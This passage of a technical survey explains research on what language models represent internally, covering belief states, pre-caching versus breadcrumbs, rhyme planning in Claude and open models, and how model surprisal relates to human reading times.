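This result need not contradict the near-perfect probes, because the experiments measure different things. A probe is trained on many examples to read the board from a fixed model. Vafa and colleagues changed the model's weights and measured how it generalized from 100 examples. With so few examples, fine-tuning probably relies on whatever is most prominent near the output, which is likely to be information about the next move. The trained transformer's hidden states were still useful for questions about the board. In a larger fine-tuning test, it identified which color had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a model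 that started from random weights.

In the same study, a transformer learned to predict planets' positions almost perfectly without learning a reusable account of the forces behind them. The team trained it on 10 million simulated sets of orbits, then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

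### Belief states

A list of Othello moves determines the board completely, but most texts leave the underlying state uncertain. In those cases, a predictor can at most infer a probability for each possible state from the prefix. The best possible set of these probabilities is called a belief state, though the term does not imply that a model has beliefs.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a source that repeats three steps: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each step a probability of 1/3. If the first bit is 1, it is twice as likely to have come from the "emit 1" step, which always produces a 1, as from the random step, which does so half the time. The next step is therefore the random one with probability 2/3 and "emit 0" with probability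 1/3.

| Text so far | Source will emit 0 | Source will emit 1 | Source will emit a random bit | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle three columns show the belief state, and the last column shows the next-token prediction. The prefixes 10 and 01 have the same prediction but different belief states. If the next bit is 0, the predictions then differ, because 100 must continue with 1 and 010 must continue with 0.

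Each row follows from an earlier one by Bayes' rule. For every state *j*,

new probability of *j* ∝ Σ over *i* of (old probability of *i*) × P(the source emits this token and moves to *j*, given that it is in *i*)

The new probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. In Othello, the sum has one term because the list of moves allows only one possible board.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources like this and looked for the belief states in the transformers' hidden states. Their first source, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. A belief state for Mess3 is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible prefixes form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final hidden state to the three probabilities, and the mapped hidden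 states formed nearly the same fractal.

Several checks suggest that the fitting method did not create the pattern. The pattern was much less clear early in training. It also appeared when the team fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the prefixes, the mapped points collapsed into the center of the triangle.

But in Mess3, different belief states always come with different next-token predictions, so a model could produce the fractal while representing only its next output. The second source was a better test because many of its belief states have the same next-token prediction. It was the exclusive-or source, but this time the reader did not know where the groups started, which gives 36 belief states.

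The team measured the distances between the model's representations of these belief states. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in those measurements (R² = 0.95), while differences between next-token predictions accounted for only 31% (R² = 0.31). So the transformer had kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token.

### Why the last layer can lose the distinction

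In the exclusive-or experiment, no single layer contained the full pattern, and the last layer represented it poorly. The team found it only by joining the hidden states from all layers at a position into one long vector. According to an earlier blog post with the same title, this happens because belief states that give the same next-token prediction can merge just before the unembedding without affecting the output.

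The merger doesn't harm later predictions either, because the last layer's update at a position affects only the output at that position. If that layer erases the difference between 10 and 01, later positions can still get it from the layers below. OthelloGPT may show a milder form of this erasure, since the error rate of Li and colleagues' probe rose from 1.7% after layer 7 to 4.6% after layer 8.

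A researcher who probes only the last layer could therefore conclude that a model has lost information it still uses. Probing vectors joined from all layers risks the opposite mistake, because they include the early layers, where the current token is easy to read. The fit to belief states shows that the information is present in a convenient form, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

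### How attention approximates the update

Exact updating computes each belief state from the one before, one token at a time. An attention step instead reads all earlier positions at once and adds together the information from them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer handles this difference on Mess3.

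They found that attention computes a simplified belief state:

starting probabilities + Σ over earlier and current tokens of (probabilities given that token alone − starting probabilities)

Each token's correction is thus independent of the others. Older tokens make smaller corrections because the source may have changed state since. In one of the team's settings, each step back multiplied the correction by 0.55. The attention weights shrank at this rate and hardly depended on which tokens were in the text.

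Adding separate corrections can count the same evidence too many times. In that setting, a single A raises the probability of the state that favors A from 0.33 to 0.60. After a long run of A's, the sum above raises it to 0.93, while exact updating raises it to about 0.82. The feed-forward step then nearly restores the correct pattern. The hidden states formed one fractal after attention and another after the feed-forward step, and the second matched the exact belief states.

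The theory also predicted that a model with one attention head, meaning a single set of attention weights, would fail on some sources. When a source changes state very often, the multiplier is negative, so the corrections should alternate between positive and negative with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't supply both. As predicted, a model with one head represented the belief states incompletely and made worse predictions. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the full pattern appeared.

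### A training objective that requires tracking

Ordinary training rewards a model for tracking what the text describes only where doing so improves some next-token prediction. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that even a perfect next-token predictor need not have a belief state in the vector that enters its output step. With the exclusive-or source, for example, the correct output after a first bit of either 0 or 1 is 50/50, so this vector can be identical for the two prefixes.

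Their model changes the task:

1. One transformer reads a prefix from left to right and turns it into a vector.
2. A second transformer reads a later part of the same text from right to left and turns it into another vector.
3. From these two vectors, the model predicts the token just after the prefix and the token just before the later part.
4. Training repeats this for many choices of where the prefix ends and the later part begins.

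When the second bit in a group of three is missing, the new objective requires the model to predict it from the bits on either side. If the third bit is 1, the second must be 1 when the first is 0, and 0 when the first is 1. The model can be right both times only if the vectors for the prefixes 0 and 1 differ, so the objective forces the prefix vector to retain the first bit.

Hu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A model whose predictions are perfect can generate the rest of the text backwards from the prefix vector. It first predicts the last token from the prefix vector and an empty ending, then the token before that from the prefix vector and the last token, and so on until it reaches the prefix. By the chain rule, the resulting texts have the correct probabilities, so the prefix vector must contain everything in the prefix that matters for the future. This is how the paper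 defines a belief state.

Researchers tested models on star graphs, in which several paths lead away from one starting point. The text lists the connections in random order, names the start and the goal, and then gives the path between them. In ordinary training, once the text has revealed the first step, the model can predict each later step by looking up the one connection that leads onwards. Models quickly learn this shortcut and then choose the first step at random, so with five paths they succeed at most a fifth of the time.

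The Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of graph in the study, including one with five paths and one with paths of 20 points. When the team removed either the right-to-left reader or the prediction of the previous token, the model guessed randomly among the paths. Probes recovered every future point of the path from the full model's prefix vector, but only some from an ordinary transformer's. When generating text, the program gives the right-to-left reader an empty ending, so the model can work like any other language model.

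The extra task slows training. On a collection of simple children's stories, the original version completed 0.2 training steps per second, while an ordinary transformer completed 3.1. Its next-token loss was also higher (1.013 against 0.929). A revised version used 2% of the possible pairs of prefix and ending and gave more weight to ordinary next-token prediction. It reached 0.8 steps per second and a loss of 0.926. The models were small; the ordinary transformer had 57 million parameters.

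### Large models and ordinary text

The sources in Shai and colleagues' experiments had three to five states and two or three tokens. For natural language, nobody can list the underlying states or calculate the correct probabilities. Language would also have far more states than a model's hidden state has numbers, so the model could hold only a compressed version of the belief state. It would keep the distinctions that help most with prediction.

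Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 test to chatbots, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one arrangement. But when two different sets of statements left the same possibilities, GPT-4 treated them consistently in only 21% of cases. The best of the eight models scored 53%. All eight are far behind current models. They also wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the results concern whole replies and not the output at one position.

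For ordinary prose, a practical method is to write pairs of prefixes that differ in one fact but have the same likely next word, as with Ann's key. The Tylenol prompts from Gurnee and colleagues are close to this design. The two versions differed in the dose but had the same next word, and the post-trained model's middle layers reflected the dose. A full test of tracking would also continue both texts in many ways and check that the outputs differ when the dose matters and only then.

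## Does a position prepare for words beyond the next one?

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a good model predicts "New". The output at "in" covers only the next token, but the hidden states there may already encode "York" and "City". If so, the model may have computed them for use at later positions, or they may be a by-product of predicting "New", since the words that point to "New" also point to "York".

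### Reading later words from one hidden state

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, looked for later words in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Their most accurate method moved a hidden state into an unrelated input:

1. They ran the model on a text and saved the hidden state at the last position after one layer.
2. They ran the model again on ten learned vectors that took the place of words. At the last of these, after the same layer, they replaced the hidden state with the saved one.
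3. They compared the model's next predictions with those it had made in the original text.

They trained the ten vectors to bring out as much information about later tokens as possible and left the model itself unchanged. The best result matched the model's own prediction for the second token ahead ("York" in the example) in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only counts of neighboring tokens. Accuracy for the second token peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked in the last layer.

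The test was easier than it sounds because it used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and because the model received that token before predicting the one after. For example, it predicted "York" after reading "New". Linear maps that used the hidden state alone were right about 25% of the time at layer 14, where the learned vectors worked best. Accuracy also depended on how predictable the text was, rising from 26% where the model gave its next token a probability below 30% to 95% where that probability was above 90%.

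In ordinary text, a position doesn't hold information about words far ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on models from three families to predict tokens at various distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from overall token frequencies.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways a hidden state could come to help with later words. In pre-caching, the model computes something at a position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful at later positions too.

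Training makes pre-caching possible because the loss at "sat" depends on the hidden states at "cat", which "sat" reads through attention. When training lowers the loss at "sat", it therefore also adjusts what the model computes at "cat".

Myopic training removes this influence. The model still reads earlier positions, but training treats their hidden states as fixed when computing the gradient of a later loss. Training therefore no longer pushes a position to compute anything that doesn't help its own prediction. If a myopic model predicts text as well as an ordinary one, then what each position computes for its own prediction is enough for later positions too, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis holds.

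Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires preparation. Each position *n* receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch, and the correct output is

*x*ₙ if the switch is off

sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀) if the switch is on

An ordinary two-layer transformer computed sin(10*x*) at each position in its first layer, even though that position had no use for the result. Its second layer then added up the ten results. The model did this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines were never needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

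The result was very different for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

| Training | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the keys and values of the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Reading earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 nats in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs supplied about 94% of the benefit. The third row shows that the ordinary model gives up very little at each position to help later ones. A model that reads an ordinary model's past but is trained only for its own predictions has a loss just 0.02 nats lower. The myopic model was slightly ahead at the start of a text, since it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it fell behind as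 the text grew.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the signal from later positions. From 70 million parameters upwards, the difference in loss between the two versions grew with model size. All eight models had already gone through ordinary training, which includes that signal, so the difference may partly measure how well each one adjusted to its removal in a short time.

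Arithmetic depends much more on preparation. The same team trained GPT-2 to multiply numbers written with the last digit first and followed by zeros, so that 73 appears as "3 7 0 0". The zeros are easy to predict, so a model can use those positions to work on the product. With five-digit numbers padded to ten digits, the ordinary model got 99% of products right, a better result than without the extra zeros. The myopic model got 5% right with the extra zeros, compared with 39% without them.

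### Three parts of the training signal

A model uses the same weights at every position, so a third possibility, besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, is that it computes something at "cat" only because the same computation is useful at other positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) separate all three effects in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

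Consider a toy model with one weight, *w*, which turns an input *x* into a hidden value *r* = *wx* at each position. The loss at position 2, *L*₂, depends on *r*₂. The loss at position 3, *L*₃, depends on *r*₃ and, through attention, on *r*₂. By the chain rule, the slope of the total loss with respect to *w* is

(∂*L*₂/∂*r*₂) *x*₂ + (∂*L*₃/∂*r*₂) *x*₂ + (∂*L*₃/∂*r*₃) *x*₃

For position 2, the first term is direct learning, which improves position 2's own prediction. The middle term is pre-caching, which makes *r*₂ more useful to position 3. Rofin and colleagues call the last term circuit sharing. It does not involve *r*₂, but it changes *w*, which in turn changes *r*₂.

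The same split works for any hidden state *r* in a real transformer, at position *i* and some layer. Let ∇*L*ⱼ be the slopes of the loss at position *j* with respect to all the weights, and let ∇*L*ⱼ* be the same slopes worked out as if *r* were a constant. Their difference is the part of the signal that passes through *r*, which gives

direct = ∇*L*ᵢ − ∇*L*ᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ over *j* > *i* of (∇*L*ⱼ − ∇*L*ⱼ*)

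shared = Σ over all *j* of ∇*L*ⱼ*

Positions before *i* can't read *r*, so the two slopes are equal for them. Adding the three parts cancels every starred term and leaves the ordinary training signal, Σ ∇*L*ⱼ.

To find out which part produced a given feature, meaning a property that a linear probe can read from the hidden state, Rofin and colleagues trained each model twice. After the first run they fitted the probe. They then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same order of data. At every step they measured how far each part of the update moved the probe's reading towards its value in the finished model:

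mismatch = ½ (reading now − reading in the finished model)²

A part's influence is the rate at which it reduces this mismatch, added up over the whole training run. Their optimizer, Adam, normally mixes past and present slopes, so they kept a separate running average for each part and used the same step size for all three.

### Features that the next token doesn't need

Two toy tasks show what happens when one part is missing. In both, a text starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In Majority, the next ten tokens all repeat the most common token from the first half. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often came right after "A" in the first half. Nothing helps the model predict the first half, because it is random, so any useful count it keeps there is either preparation for the second half or a side effect.

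The team blocked pre-caching with myopic training and blocked sharing by using separate weights for the two halves. The table gives the accuracy on the first token of the second half.

| Task | Ordinary | Separate weights | Myopic | Myopic with separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Majority needs only one attention step, which can count the tokens when the answer is due. Conditioned Majority needs two steps, one to mark each token that follows an "A" and a later one to collect the marked tokens. The marks don't improve the model's output at the positions where it makes them, so nothing in a myopic model's training rewards making them. In both tasks, probes of the first half detected the relevant features most weakly when pre-caching and sharing were both blocked, and more strongly when either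 was allowed.

The same analysis helps explain why, in models trained on Othello moves, probes recover some squares of the board better than others. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model on random games and classed an occupied square as relevant if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. Probes recovered relevant squares more accurately than irrelevant ones in every layer, and the gap widened towards the final layer. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the training signal.

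| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, and the model learns them only through pre-caching and sharing. Sharing seems to matter more. A disc that is irrelevant now will be relevant in other positions, and the model uses the same weights to track it in both cases. This explains why Vafa and colleagues found that such models tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, and why probes can still recover most of the board. The numbers come from one training run and 16 central squares, so the proportions could differ in another run.

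### Stories and a larger model

Rofin and colleagues then trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. Ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53, compared with 3.29 for myopic ones. The difference of 0.76 nats means the ordinary models assigned the actual next token about twice the probability that myopic ones did, on average.

The two teams' gaps measure different quantities, although this one looks far worse for breadcrumbs than the 0.12 nats that Wu and colleagues measured. Wu and colleagues let a later loss train the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked the training signal before it reached those weights, so a later loss could not improve how earlier positions make their information available. A myopic model of this kind learns its keys and values almost by accident. The texts, model sizes and amounts of training also differed.

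Probes identified parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from myopic and ordinary models, and direct learning influenced these features much more than pre-caching did. The exception was how far into the original story a token appeared. The models were given only 64-token excerpts, so they had to infer this from the content. In the two middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did.

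Retraining a large model twice would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, the team used an approximation. They took about 14,600 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a sum of many directions, few of them active at once. They removed one feature at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

*Q* = total change in predictions at later positions / change in the prediction at this position

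The changes are measured as KL divergences. A feature with a high *Q* mostly affects later positions, and one with a low *Q* mostly affects the next token. *Q* ranged from 0.002 for a feature related to web page code to more than 13,000 for one related to class and method definitions in programs. Features at both extremes were more often about code, mathematics or text structure than those in between. A feature for the article "An" was among the ten with the lowest *Q*.

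The team trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a hidden state, then checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, reliance on a feature correlated negatively with its *Q*, so the maps relied more on features that mainly serve the next token than on those that mainly serve later positions. We would expect the opposite if pre-caching were the reason that later words can be read from a hidden state.

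This supports breadcrumbs as the explanation for results like those of *Future Lens*, but it doesn't mean that pre-caching is rare in Gemma. A feature can be essential later without helping to predict which word appears at a given position. For example, a record that a bracket is still open will matter at some point, but it does little to help a map predict the fourth token ahead.

### How far ahead the preparation reaches

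In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used models with the design of GPT-3 Small to compare tasks that require different amounts of preparation. They compressed all the hidden states of a prefix, except those of the last layer, into a single code, and did the same for the final hidden state at each position the model wrote afterwards. They then calculated the mutual information between the codes, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. They chose this method over probes because a probe can learn part of a task itself.

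On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information was highest for the first token and fell to about a fifth of that by ten tokens later. It stayed high on a path-finding task, in which the prefix lists the connections of a small network and the model has to write a route from a start to a goal. On routes with two intermediate points, the prefix revealed more about the second point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, where fewer options remain.

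Each network had two correct routes and an incorrect decoy route. When the model wrote one correct route, its prefix still shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes the ratio fell to 1.45, and the model found a correct route only 60% of the time.

Mutual information can't show that the model uses the information the codes share. A prefix that lists a network's connections already determines the correct routes, so the codes could share some information even if the model never searched for a route. The contrast between the tasks is more informative than either result alone, because the same method found a short horizon in one task and a long horizon in the other.

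### A rhyme before the line is written

Poetry offers a clean test in ordinary language, because a rhyme fixes a word well in advance. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that components of the hidden state at the line break represented "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey's team suppressed those components, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When they inserted a component for "green", the line ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

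*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model. One turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a hidden state. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original hidden state. The descriptions can be richer than the Jacobian lens's lists of single words, and they capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

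At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned "rabbit" repeatedly. This alone is weak evidence, because the copy that writes the description is a language model and could have guessed the rhyme from a mention of carrots. The team therefore changed the hidden state:

1. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. They turned the original and the edited descriptions back into hidden states and took the difference.
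3. They added this difference to the model's hidden state at the line break, and nowhere else.

When the edit was strong enough, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The team notes that the edit may simply have made "mouse" more likely in general.

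The same paper describes a case of preparation in arithmetic. Opus 4.6 had to solve a problem using a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question, and evidence from a separate method of tracing the model's computations supported this. That method found features for numbers ending in 91 at positions in the user's question, and showed that the final answer drew on them more than on the tool's result. Doing the sum early doesn't help the model predict the next word of the question, so this is hard to explain as breadcrumbs.

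The descriptions are not always accurate. In the rhyme example, they quoted phrases about a white jacket and summer painting that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at several neighboring positions. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the method also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every hidden state it describes.

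### Rhymes in open models

Three studies from 2026 looked for the same behavior in open models, and they disagree about how common it is.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference at one position while the model wrote a couplet. This changed the rhyme in nearly all the models. It also changed the words before the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models filled in a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

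Ma and Rui tested where models store the rhyme of a couplet. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. They replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of samples, and they traced most of the effect to five attention heads. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, but changing the hidden state at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. These two models apparently attend back to the word they have to rhyme with, even though the rhyming word can also be predicted from the hidden state at the line break.

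Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply a stricter standard to Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it so that the later word fits. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" at "Texas" and use it later, but it would write "is" anyway, so this isn't planning by their standard.

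By this standard, the 14-billion-parameter model does plan over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct article is "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Features for "accountant" were already active at "is". Removing them made "an" less likely, and strengthening them when the model had wrongly produced "a" made "an" more likely. The two smallest models always produced "a".

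Near the end of a couplet's second line, however, the models attended to the end of the first line and retrieved features for its sound. Changing those features changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the largest model, along with some of the words before it. But the altered words didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones did. Hanna and Ameisen found only occasional plans for short phrases such as "in the night".

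### Where the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement about small models arises because the teams define planning differently. Changing the hidden state at the last word of a line may work much like changing the word itself. If a model reads "fright" as though it ended in another sound, it will rhyme with that sound, whether or not it chose a word in advance. Maar and colleagues count the result as evidence of a plan when the later words also shift. Ma and Rui look for a plan at the line break, and find that most models hold information there but don't use it.

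One conflict is harder to resolve. Maar and colleagues report that the second line leads up to its rhyme in every model they tested, including Qwen3 models, while Hanna and Ameisen find little sign of this in Qwen3. Maar and colleagues test whether the second line alone suggests the right rhyme more often than chance, so even a weak tendency would pass. A line might also suggest a fitting word without any plan, just by staying on the topic of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen use a more demanding test, which checks whether a new rhyme leads the model to write a line that suits it better than the old line did.

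Planning also differs from pre-caching, although both involve later words. Working out "accountant" to choose "an" improves the very next prediction, so even myopic training would encourage it. This is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it isn't pre-caching. The sines in Wu and colleagues' task are pre-caching but not planning, because the model computes them only for later use and they don't affect anything it writes in between. How much performance a model loses under myopic training therefore doesn't settle whether models plan.

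The results on Claude don't contradict the evidence for breadcrumbs in small models. The myopic experiments on language stopped at 2.8 billion parameters and averaged over ordinary text, where few words are fixed far in advance. The rhyming results come from much more capable models, on a task chosen because it rewards looking ahead. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, though, because among large open models, Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme stored at the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did not. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the type of training also matters. Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, so the model never has to continue from its own mistaken "a". In reinforcement learning it does, which may favor planning more.

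## What can be learned from the outputs over a whole text?

Researchers had to look inside the model for the planning experiments, but they can also learn a lot from its outputs alone over a whole text. A single pass over a finished text gives the surprisal of every token after the first.

### How long people take to read

People slow down at unexpected words. According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal, so each halving of a word's probability should add the same amount of reading time. To test this, researchers add up the surprisals of the tokens in each word and fit two formulas to measured reading times. One formula uses basic properties such as word length, and the other also uses surprisal. The more the second formula improves on the first, the better the model's surprisal predicts reading times.

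Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared surprisal from 17 models with human reading times. The models came from three families and ranged from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and from eye-tracking records of 10 people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, each larger model fit the reading times worse, although the larger models predicted the text better.

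The larger models' surprisals at names, other nouns and adjectives were too low to predict how long people take to read them. A large model gives "Presley" a high probability after "Elvis", but people take longer over names than over ordinary nouns. On the words that contributed most to this mismatch, the average surprisals of the smallest and largest models typically differed by more than 2 bits (one bit is 0.693 nats), so the largest model gave these words more than four times the probability that the smallest did.

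Larger models fit reading times less well, and this doesn't seem to be because they saw the test texts in training. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found little overlap between five sets of reading texts and two training collections, and larger models still did worse when their training data barely overlapped with the texts. The amount of training seems to matter more. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found that most models fit reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and that the fit worsened with more training.

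Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest a reason. On a first pass, the eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to prepare that movement even sooner. The brain may not have time to take in the whole context, so reading speed may depend on simpler statistics, such as how often a word follows the one before it. Early in training, a model's predictions come to resemble these word-pair statistics, and later they move away. Michaelov and Levy compared versions of models from three families, saved at different points in training. The more a version's surprisals resembled word-pair surprisals, the better they matched reading times. The correlation was 0.88 to 0.99, depending on the model family, the set of readers and the measure of reading time.

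The pattern doesn't hold for every text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models on the same data and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking records. The table shows how much surprisal from the models late in training improved the prediction of total reading time, measured as a gain in log-likelihood. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because they grow with the number of observations.

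| Text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Word statistics explain only part of this. As the largest model trained, its resemblance to three-word statistics fell equally on the novel and the news reports. But its fit to total reading time fell from its peak by only 3% on the novel, compared with 24% on the news. The novel was the only story in the study, so genre could be the reason. However, Michaelov and Levy also used records of people reading a novel, in English, and the models closest to word-pair statistics did best on those records.

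Part of the problem may be the focus on the final output. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, computed surprisal from the inner layers of large models and found that it fit human data comparably well or better. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) found that hidden states from early layers predicted the first look at a word better than surprisal did, while surprisal better predicted total reading time.

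Predictability in context may also matter less than these studies suggest, because common words are both quick to read and easy to predict. In *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) estimated word frequency and surprisal from the same model and confirmed that frequency can be the stronger predictor.

Surprisal predicts reading times worst for sentences that mislead the reader. "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef" seems at first to be about a girl feeding a lamb, but it means that someone fed the lamb to her. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes an experiment in which "was" and the next two words took over 300 milliseconds longer to read than in a version that began "The girl who was fed". GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about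 4 bits higher. Each bit adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time in ordinary text, so surprisal predicts a delay of only about 8 milliseconds. Timkey and colleagues tested whether the prediction is too low because models can represent more interpretations of a sentence at once than people can. Limiting a model to fewer interpretations increased the predicted delay, but it was still far shorter than the measured one.

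Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on reading times for garden-path sentences. The resulting models' surprisals captured the delays on such sentences outside the training set, and predicted ordinary reading better than before fine-tuning. So some next-word probabilities account for both, though this doesn't show that readers' expectations match them. Yoshida and colleagues ask what evidence could then refute surprisal theory.

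### How much earlier text helps

Tokens late in a text are usually easier to predict than early ones because the model has more context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) averaged the loss at each position over many texts and measured how much lower it was at the 500th token than at the 50th. At the start of training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability at the later position.

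During the same period, the models developed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced the benefit of context. For large models, most of the evidence is that the two changes happened at the same time.

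The difference was about 0.4 nats in both small and large models, but they may not use context equally well. A model whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 has the same difference as one whose loss falls from 2.5 to 2.1, although the second predicts better at both positions and probably had less room to improve. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the loss late in a text separately from the improvement since the beginning. It measures loss at up to 4,096 positions in 10,000 documents.

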